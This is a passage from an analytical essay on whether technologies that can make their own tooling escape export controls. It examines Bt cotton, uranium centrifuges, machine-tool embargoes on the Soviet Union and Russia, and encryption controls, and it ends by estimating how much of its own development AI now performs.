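| Approved Bt hybrid | 1,489 | 999 |
| Unapproved Bt hybrid, first generation | 1,148 | 1,148 |
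| Unapproved Bt hybrid, second generation | 492 | 734 |

The second generation yielded 36% less than the first, a large built-in penalty, but it still yielded 12% more than an ordinary hybrid and cost less. A farmer who couldn't afford new Bt seed did better with a poor copy than with the best legal seed at a similar price. These are averages from one season in one state, but Ramaswami and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for differences in land, location and other inputs.

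Ramaswami and colleagues quote an Indian official who thought control was impossible on such a scale. They disagree, because the government could have pursued the relatively few people who produced hybrid seed instead of millions of growers. They argue that state governments chose not to act because farmers liked the seed. Their argument is convincing for first-generation seed, but less so for the second generation, which any grower could save and the law allowed farmers to exchange.

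Legal seed overtook illegal seed in 2006. That year state governments imposed price controls that halved the price of legal Bt seed, which had cost four times as much as ordinary hybrids. The regulator had also been approving many more varieties since 2004. Cheaper and better legal seed probably did more than policing to reduce the illegal trade, but the trade continued. A survey of 200 growers in Gujarat found illegal seed on 60% of their cotton area in 2007. More recently, Subash's *Unauthorised herbicide-tolerant cotton varieties circulate in Dhar district of Madhya Pradesh* reported that nearly half of the more than 80 households surveyed admitted buying a newer type of unapproved cotton seed.

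### Which controls held

Controls on the living material were the weakest. They had to work perfectly from the start, because one vial of microbes or sack of seed could be grown to replace everything the authorities seized. The Soviet Union had penicillin strains years before Britain restricted the extractors, and burning the Gujarat crop could not stop the seed from spreading once other growers had the parent lines. Monsanto's court victory over Bowman is a partial exception, but that control worked by making one farmer pay for copies he had already grown.

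Controls on equipment worked better, though mainly to gain time. They helped most where the buyer had no ready substitute, and least where civilian industry already owned the same machines, as in Iraq. Inspectors could also count the controlled equipment.

The control built into hybrids worked best against ordinary farmers, because it needed no inspectors or courts and worked even in countries that recognised no patent. Its weakness was that anyone who obtained the parent lines could grow more of them. It also protected the seed companies' income better than it prevented the spread of the Bt gene, which even the poor copies often carried.

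## Uranium centrifuges: when states can build the machines themselves

Centrifuges can't be used to make parts for other centrifuges, but a country with good enough machine tools can make every part itself. Centrifuges therefore show what happens to export controls once buyers can make the parts as well as suppliers can.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium so that the heavier atoms gather towards the outside, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine changes the mixture only slightly, so a plant links many of them in groups called cascades. Most power reactors need uranium that is a few percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this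 kind of material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. The same machines can supply a reactor or a bomb, so governments that want nuclear power can't simply ban them.

### Four layers of control

The United States began by denying centrifuges to other countries. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling them to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). Governments have since built a more elaborate system of controls with four layers, which Acton describes in detail in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*.

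| Layer | Main control |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | International inspectors check how much each country has |
| Centrifuges and parts designed for them | Suppliers sell only under inspection, and rarely sell enrichment technology at all |
| Components with other industrial uses | Exporters need a licence |
| Machine tools that make the components | Exporters need a licence for the more capable ones |

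Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check an enrichment plant's material by arithmetic, because the uranium-235 that enters must equal the amount that leaves in the product and the waste. They cannot physically stop a government from building a bomb. Acton compares inspections to burglar alarms rather than door locks, since they are meant to deter governments through the risk of early exposure.

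The other three layers depend on exporters. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of governments, first met in 1971 to agree on a list of specially designed nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, added a list of goods that also have ordinary uses, such as certain pressure gauges. These goods are the hardest to control because about 110 countries can make at least one of them. When Britain restricted the Podbielniak extractor, it had only one American machine to watch.

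The system was also weak for much of its history. The Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought centrifuge components from Western companies. The group then tightened its rules, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control such exports. The 2015 agreement with Iran went further by letting inspectors monitor where Iran made and stored its centrifuge parts. Charles Hindley had proposed something similar for Britain's machine makers in 1843.

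### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that these controls can no longer stop states from acquiring a basic centrifuge. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. The evidence included previously secret American and British government studies and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

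The study compares how much help each programme had and how many people and skills it needed. Thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to a summary by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA (in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). Fourteen acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp thinks many or most of today's developing countries could match those resources.

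The basic machine dates from the 1960s and is no harder to make now, while ordinary industry has improved a great deal. In the 1950s, when the United States designed its policy, making a centrifuge required the best manufacturing tools available. Kemp finds that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, nearly any state could make a simple centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control.

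This conclusion applies only to simple centrifuges. Kemp accepts that controls still limit the spread of high-performance machines and of other routes to a bomb. Controls also force a government to solve problems that a supplier could have solved for it. But a small plant with simple machines is very hard to detect, and Acton thinks that finding such plants is almost certainly the IAEA's biggest technical challenge.

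The counts warrant some caution. Programmes that failed early may have left few records, which would make success look more common than it was. Several of the successful countries, such as Italy and Sweden, also had strong engineering industries, so their experience may be a weak guide to what a much poorer country could do. A team that gets a few centrifuges working still has to make many more and run them together for a long time.

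Acton's list of working plants counts against Kemp only if the states that used foreign designs needed them. In 2016 fourteen states operated enrichment plants, and at least six of them had used foreign technology. The United States and France bought machines from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, under terms that hid the design from the buyers. China bought from Russia. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea used designs based on technology taken illegally from Urenco, and Brazil and India may have done so too. But the United States bought centrifuges even though it had the engineers to develop its own, much as Britain bought American machine tools that its own shops could have made.

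### Changing motives

Kemp concludes that governments should rely less on denying technology and more on reducing the desire for nuclear weapons. If a country wants a bomb because it feels threatened, other countries would have to reduce the threat. If it wants status, they would have to treat leaders who seek nuclear weapons with contempt rather than admiration. Kemp's model is chemical and biological weapons, which few governments now want to be associated with. Building the same attitude to nuclear weapons would take time and, in Kemp's view, would require the United States to look seriously at the purpose of its own arsenal.

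Some statistical work supports this. In a research briefing, *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics (2018) used more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2012 to study what makes governments give up nuclear programmes. Policies worked best when they made the target feel more secure, and the most common forms of pressure were more likely to encourage a programme than to reverse it. These results are hard to interpret, however, because other governments put the most pressure on the countries most determined to get a bomb, which would often persist regardless.

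Reducing demand is also difficult, because no government can settle Pakistan's quarrel with India by itself, whereas a customs service can refuse an export licence on its own authority. Kemp does not propose abolishing export controls, so the practical disagreement is about how much to expect from them.

### The Khan network and other suppliers

Kemp's critics argue that what a country could do alone matters less than what governments seeking nuclear weapons have actually done. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, find that roughly two dozen countries pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years and that almost all of them depended heavily on foreign supplies. Most also benefited from another country's secret information. (Houston Wood, the third author, had written the 2008 article on centrifuges with Kemp.)

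Pakistan is the best-known example. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and brought centrifuge designs home. Pakistan then bought parts and equipment from foreign companies. Khan later ran a network that sold Pakistan's centrifuge technology, which reached Libya, Iran and North Korea. Printing had also spread from Mainz through people who had worked where the machines were, but Khan could order equipment from suppliers around the world, which Gutenberg's apprentices could not.

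Libya had money and a willing supplier, but never got a working enrichment programme. Kemp attributes this to Libya's own institutions, and thinks the same may be true of Iraq, because a government must know how to run a research programme whatever equipment it can buy. Montgomery puts more weight on tacit knowledge and the difficulty of the design. Either way, a country that can't organise the work gains little from a full set of drawings. Joseph Hague likewise gained little from his smuggled spinning mule.

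Kemp and Albright are partly counting different countries. Kemp's twenty include several that built centrifuges and never tried to make a bomb, while Albright and colleagues look at countries that wanted one. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 countries can build centrifuges unaided and that 10 want nuclear weapons. If those 10 are typical, 6 of them can build centrifuges unaided, and export controls could stop at most 4. If countries with weak industries are more likely to want a bomb, and 8 of the 10 need help, controls could stop up to 8. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from knowing that most countries could build a centrifuge.

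Importing parts does not prove that a country had to import them. Albright and colleagues point out that even advanced economies rarely try to make everything themselves. A nuclear programme may buy a good pump abroad because that is quicker than making one. If exporters refused to sell, the programme might fail, or it might take another few years and make the pump itself.

Those few years are the main benefit that defenders of export controls claim. Acton thinks the tighter rules introduced after 1991 almost certainly slowed the secret programmes discovered later. Controls can also expose a programme, because a nuclear buyer usually works through front companies, brokers, shippers and banks, any of which may attract attention. Albright and colleagues want governments to keep watch lists of goods, because a combination of orders can look suspicious even when each order has an innocent explanation.

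Iran shows the value and limits of the delay. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005. Ten years later, Iran still had not built a weapon and accepted limits on its centrifuges, but export controls had not stopped it from installing about 19,000 of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said in late 2025 that enrichment had stopped because military strikes that June had damaged the plants. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived.

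### Does North Korea make its own parts?

North Korea is a harder test because it has been under heavy sanctions and has its own machine-tool industry. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Hecker (2010), one of the visitors, had expected an enrichment programme but was stunned by its size and sophistication.

Three years later Kemp and Joshua Pollack, an arms-control specialist, used North Korea's scientific publications and news media to argue that the country was learning, or had already learned, to make the key parts and materials itself. If they were right, foreign governments would lose the power to refuse a sale. The Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts* explains that they would also lose sight of the programme, since there would be no imports to track. Pollack said that export controls, sanctions and cargo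 seizures had probably reached the limit of their effectiveness.

Machine tools mattered as much as centrifuge parts, because a country that has them can make parts for a centrifuge, a tractor or another machine tool. North Korea makes computer-controlled machine tools and exports some. 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013) names the Huichon General Machine-Tool Plant, which Kim Jong Il visited in 2009, as one possible source of centrifuge components.

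David Albright and Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, replied within weeks. According to Space Daily (2013), they had learned that North Korea had recently imported restricted computer-controlled machine tools from China. The imports suggested that it could not make tools of that quality itself. They also thought that a machine in one of the photographs looked European, though Pollack and Kemp had taken it to be North Korean. The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013) adds that nobody knew how much North Korea had stockpiled before sanctions tightened. Albright and Heinonen wanted stricter controls, with China's help.

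Neither side's evidence was strong. Pollack and Kemp's paper was still an unpublished draft, and state media have an obvious reason to exaggerate what the country can make. The Chinese purchases don't show that North Korea needed imported machine tools, because a country may import a tool simply because it is better than the local one.

North Korea could have built all 2,000 centrifuges that Hecker saw from its stockpile of imported materials. Heinonen (2020), in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, reports Albright's estimate that the country's purchases in about 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. But Heinonen notes that nobody has found evidence of North Korea buying one special steel this type of centrifuge requires. Perhaps it bought the steel unnoticed or learned to make it.

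38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) describes photographs, published by state media in September 2024, of centrifuges that differed from those of 2010. North Korea could not easily have built a new machine from a stock of finished parts for the old one. The change therefore suggests that its engineers can develop a design as well as copy it, although they may still use imported materials and tools.

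North Korea has continued building since then. In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, and an expanded annex operating at a second site, Kangson (The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)). By late October builders had finished the outside of a further extension at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). North Korea probably has a third enrichment site at Kusong.

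IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, so they rely on satellite images and published material. Such evidence can mislead. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that Kangson looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge components, but the IAEA now counts it as an enrichment plant.

Pollack and Kemp's forecast has held up better than their critics' hopes, in that sanctions have not stopped North Korea from building more centrifuges or changing their design. Their claim about how North Korea does this remains unproven, because nobody outside the country has shown what share of the parts, materials and machine tools is made there. Smuggling and old stockpiles could account for some of the growth. Where the parts and tools come from may now matter little to anyone trying to limit the number of centrifuges, but it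 matters for the thesis, since only domestic production would involve North Korea making its own tooling.

### Many capable states, few weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. We might expect far more nuclear-armed states if Kemp is right about how easy centrifuges are to build. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) describes the frequent warning that North Korea and Iran could set off a runaway process in which one country after another gets the bomb.

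Most countries that could make weapons material have not gone on to build weapons. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) finds that over five decades such states have usually delayed building weapons or forgone them. Kemp suggests that many are content to have the option. A country like Sweden or Italy has little need for nuclear weapons, and building them would risk its valuable economic and security ties with governments that oppose their spread.

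The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 probably helps discourage states from building bombs. Almost every country belongs to it, and Jenkins thinks members value the assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs either. Jenkins writes that only nine members are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. That count must leave out North Korea, which the IAEA found in breach of its obligations in 1994 and which later left the treaty and tested a bomb. Campbell Craig, introducing H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), also credits the wider system of treaties and institutions with persuading some capable states to hold back.

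Supply controls may have contributed to this restraint, because a weapon that is slow and expensive to get is easier to give up. Acton estimates that developing a useful enrichment capacity costs at least a few hundred million dollars, with or without stolen designs. A government that only mildly wants a bomb may decide not to spend that much. So most governments' restraint doesn't show that the controls are unnecessary.

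### When the tooling can be made at home

The centrifuge cases count against part of the thesis, because controls weakened on a technology that doesn't reproduce itself. The centrifuge stayed much the same while machine tools, which governments have also tried to embargo, became better and more common for reasons that had little to do with uranium. Controls on any fixed design will tend to weaken as general industry improves.

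Controls weaken unevenly once a country can make the components itself. Refusing to sell them then achieves little, and inspectors lose the trail of orders that might have exposed the programme. Controls on the best machine tools and on high-performance centrifuges can last longer, because the supplier is still ahead. A country limited to simple machines can compensate by building more of them, but this takes time and a larger plant, which gives others more chance of noticing the programme.

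The value of that time depends on how governments use it. A ten-year delay achieves little against a government like North Korea's, which still wants the weapon afterwards, but it can achieve a good deal if the government changes, a rival becomes less threatening or the two sides reach an agreement. Export controls and efforts to reduce demand therefore conflict less than Kemp's argument sometimes suggests.

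## Did these technologies spread faster, and is that why controls failed?

Most of the individual cases, like printing, have no counterpart in a similar trade that could not make its own tools. Testing the second premise requires data on many technologies, including ones that never made any of their own equipment.

### How long technologies take to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) has the best-known data of this kind, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Records of first use are often missing, so the study infers when a country started using a technology from how its use grew later. Use of a new technology tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly, so if two countries are compared, the one where growth is slowing faster probably started more recently.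 The method gave usable estimates for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs with enough data.

In a 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn find that differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries for 18%. Whether technologies can make their own tooling could explain some of the differences between them, but so could when they were invented. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later.

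An update published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, and it ranges from 117 years for spinning spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. The paper's estimates imply that the typical lag, in years, is about

e^(4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820))

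By this formula, a technology invented 62 years after another has half the lag. Part of the decline may be an artefact, because the data for a recent technology exclude countries that have not yet adopted it. Only 32 countries have estimates for 4G.

The formula gives 14 years for a technology invented in 1973, the year to which Fink and colleagues date three of their technologies. Personal computers and mobile phones each took 14 years on average, and electric cars took 37. Computers and phones spread equally fast even though engineers use computers to design more computers, while phones contribute very little to the making of phones. This is only one comparison, and a computer is a weak example of a machine that makes its own tooling, since it can't fabricate a chip. Still, the comparison shows how easily other factors could hide any effect.

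Neither study includes machine tools, printing presses, 3D printers or bioreactors. A direct test would estimate each technology's closure and check whether those with high closure spread sooner than their price, demand and date would predict. No study appears to have done this. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, a paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito from the same research programme, finds that countries rank in much the same order for adoption whichever technology is measured. Wealth, skills and institutions probably explain more of that order than any property of the machines.

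### Hybrid maize

Hybrid maize spread very quickly among American farmers even though they had to buy new seed every year. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic, to the share of maize land planted with hybrids in each state and farming district:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the share at which growth stops, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes 4.39/b years. In Iowa b was close to 1, so this took little more than four years. The illegal soybeans in Brazil, which farmers could replant, took about six years to spread from a few sacks of seed to cover one district. The two periods start from different levels of adoption, but there is no sign here that seed spreads much faster when farmers can copy it.

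Griliches explained the differences between places mainly by profit. Seed companies entered the districts where they expected to sell the most seed for the least effort, and farmers switched faster where hybrids raised their earnings more. Griliches later attributed the spread mainly to the rising yield of hybrids compared with ordinary maize and the falling price of the seed.

Griliches (1960) found the same S-shaped pattern in farmers' use of combine harvesters, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters, none of which can make another machine. Hybrid maize is a less clean comparison, because seed companies could expand their supply quickly only because maize multiplies. But it still separates two conditions that the thesis treats as one: rapid spread among users may require that somebody can produce copies cheaply, but it doesn't require that the users can do so themselves.

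### Why buyers who could copy often don't

Production of machinery is highly concentrated, whereas we would expect it to be widely dispersed by now if the ability to copy machines made countries self-sufficient. Eaton and Kortum, in *Trade in capital goods* (2001), found that a handful of advanced countries did most of the world's innovation and were the main exporters of capital goods (the equipment that firms use in production). Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi, in *Capital Goods Trade, Relative Prices, and Economic Development* (2017), found that ten countries accounted for almost 80% of world production. Malawi imported 14 times as much equipment as it made. Poverty is not the only reason for importing, because Australia, a rich country, imported almost twice as much as it made.

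Machine tools follow this pattern too. According to VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), a report by the German machine-tool builders' association, the world produced €76.1 billion worth in 2025, of which China made 36%. Germany came second, and few countries can be better able to copy a machine tool. Yet its imports equalled 46% of its home market, with Switzerland the largest supplier. (About a fifth of these imports came from German companies' own plants abroad.)

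The explanation is that being able to copy a machine doesn't make copying cheaper than buying. In the model that Mutreja and colleagues use, each country gets each good from whichever supplier can deliver it at the lowest cost. A shop builds its own machine only if

c < p × τ

where c is what the machine would cost to build at home, p is the foreign price and τ is a multiplier for freight, duty and other obstacles. Suppose a lathe costs $50,000 abroad and a local shop could build one for $65,000. If freight and duty add 10%, the imported lathe costs $55,000 and the shop buys it. If an export ban forces the shop to use a smuggler who adds 25%, the price is $62,500 and the shop still buys. If the smuggler adds 40%, the price is $70,000 and the shop builds its own.

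This is a problem for the second premise, because in ordinary trade the ability to copy may go unused and so do little to speed a technology's spread. It gives some support to the third premise, though. In the example, a ban can't raise the cost of a lathe above $65,000 for a buyer who can build one, while a buyer who can't would have to pay whatever the smuggler asked or go without. The ability to copy therefore matters most when someone tries to cut off the supply. Its value depends on how much worse or more expensive the home-made machine is.

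Buying can also lead to copying. According to Mazzoleni's *The Role of Sales Agents in the Diffusion of U.S. Machine Tool*, American machine tools reached Europe around 1900 largely through local sales agents, who demonstrated the machines and trained people to run them. One British importer, Charles Churchill, recalled that customers had called the tools "American rubbish". The Berlin firm Ludwig Loewe equipped a factory with American machines in the 1870s, began building similar ones for sale, and later became an agent for several American makers. Those makers complained that Loewe imitated their designs, but its promotion of American methods also increased demand for their products.

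### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It operated from 1950 to 1994 without a treaty. Members agreed on lists of goods to control, and each government issued its own licences.

The Soviet Union was one of the world's largest makers of machine tools, but it lagged in making large machines with precise computer control. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine supplied a Leningrad shipyard with eight milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. CoCom rules forbade the sale because the machines could move a cutter in several directions at once and so follow the curve of a propeller blade. Toshiba Machine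 had told the Japanese government it was exporting a simpler model. An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985.

When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said that smoother propellers had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. Estimates of the cost of restoring the American navy's advantage ran to tens of billions of dollars. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on both companies.

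The machines probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but nobody has shown how much. The submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and a submarine's noise depends on its engines and their mountings as well as its propeller. An American spy ring had also told the Soviet navy how easily its submarines could be tracked, which gave it a reason to make them quieter. Norwegian police found that other Western companies had been selling the Soviet Union similar machines since the 1970s.

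Self-reproduction had little to do with this failure. The shipyard needed only a few machines and got them because a company wanted the sale and lied about it. If anything, the case suggests that even a country with a huge machine-tool industry could want the best foreign machines enough to break the rules to get them.

### Russia since 2022

Russia inherited much of that industry, but it declined after the Soviet collapse. Aris (2026), in *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions*, notes that the decline came just as computer control was transforming machine tools elsewhere. Russian firms had little reason to develop machines when they could buy better and cheaper ones abroad. A country that once passed the NASA team's Fertility Test can therefore later fail it.

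After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries and Japan restricted sales of machine tools to Russia. Published figures on Russia's dependence on imported tools differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of machine tools, 2024 | 98.3% | Consultancy ATK+ |
| Share of spending on machine tools and tooling that went abroad, 2025 | 75–80% | Russian government newspaper |
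| Domestic share of the market, 2026 | 34%, up from 12–15% five years earlier | Industry estimates |
| Domestic share of a Russian-made machine | 70% | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Imported share of computer controls and sensors | 80–95% | Ukrainian intelligence |

The first figure, which www1.ru's *Импортозамещение на «бумаге»* (2025) traces to ATK+, is the least plausible. Russia made 11,361 metalworking machine tools in 2024, and if these were only 1.7% of the machines sold there, Russian firms would have bought about 670,000 that year. The spending figure comes from Tikhonova's *Инструмент независимости* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's official newspaper, which had no obvious reason to make the domestic industry look weak.

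Aris quotes an industry participant who puts growth at 30 to 40% a year. But Tikhonova reports that output fell to 11,247 machines in 2025, the first decline in seven years. Official statistics in Росстат's *О промышленном производстве в 2025 году* (2026) show a drop of about 10% in forging and pressing machines. The head of the Russian machine-tool association told Tikhonova that the central bank's tight monetary policy had made it hard for customers to invest. Euromaidan Press' *Russia imports more food, fewer machines as sanctions tighten* reports that imports of machinery, equipment and vehicles fell 8.7% in 2025, and weak demand may explain part of that fall too.

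The last two rows of the table, which 112.ua quotes from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, show how closure figures can mislead, because a machine can be 70% Russian and still be useless without a foreign controller.

China has replaced most of the lost supply. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) reports that China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20% before the invasion to 62% at the end of 2022, and that China held 71% of the Russian market in 2024. A Ukrainian research group quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector* puts China's share of imports at 80 to 90% in 2023 and 2024. But China also depends on foreign parts. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) reports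 that some of the Chinese machines in Russian arms plants contain European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

Russia also still uses Western machines it bought earlier. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machines at 160 arms plants, and 80% of them had probably arrived before the invasion, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). Leaked documents described by Yurchenko (2026) in *Investigation* show that a Russian firm with Swiss links kept such machines running during the war. To stop this, an embargo would also have to cut off spare parts and repairs.

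Denying Russia foreign equipment has hurt its industry. In a survey by a Russian business association, 52% of companies had found no replacement for foreign equipment, according to Tseiko (2026), in *Исключение электроники*. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claims in *russian Industry Imitates Import Substitution, Degrading Technologically* (2026) that many firms have adapted by accepting lower quality. Ukraine has an interest in showing both that Russia depends on imports and that tighter sanctions would work, but the Russian survey also suggests that the imports are hard to replace. The controls have not stopped Russia from making weapons, but they have made it dependent on China, and its own machine shops have not made up for the lost imports in more than four years.

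### Encryption software

In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, by classing it as a weapon for export purposes. The software was easy to copy but did not make its own tools. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher used his institute's spare computing power to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

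The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned them to rebuild the program. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption programs, because the mathematics was public. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000, under pressure from companies that were losing sales.

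The policy failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but it delayed strong encryption for ordinary users, who relied on whatever their browser included. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make some websites use the old export-grade keys.

PGP could not write better encryption software or build a computer, but cheap copying, public knowledge and commercial demand were enough to defeat the control on it. So when controls on a self-reproducing technology fail, that is weak evidence that self-reproduction was the cause, especially if the technology was also easy to copy or smuggle.

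### The cases we don't hear about

The familiar cases are also a biased sample. Writers who want to show that a technology can't be controlled look for controls that failed. Historians have more to study when a ban fails, because it leads to smuggling, trials and angry debates, whereas the only trace of a successful ban may be a buyer who gave up.

If historians write about failures more often than successes, controls can seem to have failed much more often than they did. Suppose governments tried to control 40 self-reproducing technologies and failed with 20 of them. If historians wrote about 18 of the failures and only 2 of the successes, controls would have failed in 90% of the known cases, although the true rate was 50%. Readers would also need a similar count for technologies that don't reproduce to tell whether self-reproduction made any difference. Failures can also be undercounted,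 because a government may believe a control is working when it hasn't noticed the leaks.

A list of failed controls would leave out smallpox, which shows that self-reproduction alone doesn't make control impossible. The virus multiplies in any suitable cell culture, yet since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept it. Vaccination had already eliminated it from nature, and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it. The control is not perfect; in 2014 workers found forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington. Smallpox is also not a production technology, so it is weak evidence about lathes.

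The cases also differ in what governments tried to control, which was often not the part that reproduced. The table compares them.

| Case | What was reproduced | Main outside input | What was controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery, to 1843 | Machine tools, by skilled workshops | Mechanics and iron | Textile machines; skilled workers until 1824 | Widespread leaks, perhaps some delay; repealed |
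| English printing, 1586–1695 | Type and trained printers | Presses and paper | Printers, presses, founders and apprentices | Number of shops held until 1641; content did not |
| Open-source 3D printers | Plastic parts | Motors and electronics | Gun files; future printers in two US states | Files still circulate; printer rules not yet in force |
| Soviet penicillin | Mould | Extractors and experience | Extractors and complete plants | Some delay |
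| Iraqi biological weapons | Microbes | Fermenters and growth medium | Fermenters and other equipment | Slowed; Iraq used civilian equipment |
| Brazilian soybeans | Seed | Land and ordinary farm supplies | Planting of unapproved seed | Failed; legalised |
| Indian hybrid cotton | Seed, by growers with the parent lines | Parent lines and hand labour | Unapproved seed | Spread; cheaper legal seed later overtook it |
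| Uranium centrifuges | Nothing | Machine tools, materials and skill | Designs, parts, materials and machine tools | Delay; several states still succeeded |
| Soviet milling machines, 1980s | Ordinary machine tools | Advanced machines and controls | Advanced machines and controls | Evaded; damage disputed |
| Russian machine tools, since 2022 | Some machine tools | Computer controls and sensors | Machine tools and parts | Supply moved to China; quality and choice suffered |
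| Encryption, 1990s | Nothing, though computers copied the software | Computers | Exports of strong encryption | Failed against determined users; delayed wider use |

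## How much of its own development AI now does

To make a better AI model, a company has to think of improvements, write code, run experiments, prepare training data and test the results. It also needs chips, the factories that make them, and electricity. All of this is tooling, and AI supplies much more of some parts than of others. Copying an existing model takes only computers, so closure here means the share of the tooling for a better model that AI itself supplies.

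### What a better model needs

Much of the evidence comes from one American company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses them heavily in its own research. Other companies may be ahead or behind. The table summarises the division of work between people and AI in late 2026.

| Input | What AI supplies | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Most of it, at Anthropic | Direction and review |
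| Research ideas | Many suggestions | Most choices of goal and direction |
| Experiments | Setting up, running and analysing many of them | Computing power |
| Training data | Practice problems, sample answers and grading | Human writing and expert judgement |
| Evaluation | Marking work with checkable answers | Designing useful tests and judging open-ended work |
| Chips | Parts of the design | Manufacture |
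| Chip factories | Help with software and planning | Buildings, machines, materials and workers |
| Power | Help with software and planning | Power stations and grids |

As with the hypothetical metal-cutting machine, closure depends on whether it is measured by tasks or by value. Suppose a research project spends $70 million on computing and $30 million on staff. If AI took over all the staff's work, closure would be nearly complete by tasks but only 30% by value, and the AI would need extra chips to do the work. Unlike a RepRap's owner, an AI company can partly make up for a shortage of what it has to buy from outside, because better software gets more out of the same chips.

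### Code and tasks

The technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a lower figure. People still direct and review the work. Neither figure shows how much faster research has become, because coding is only one part of it and some of the new code would not have been worth writing by hand.

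In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, concluded that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

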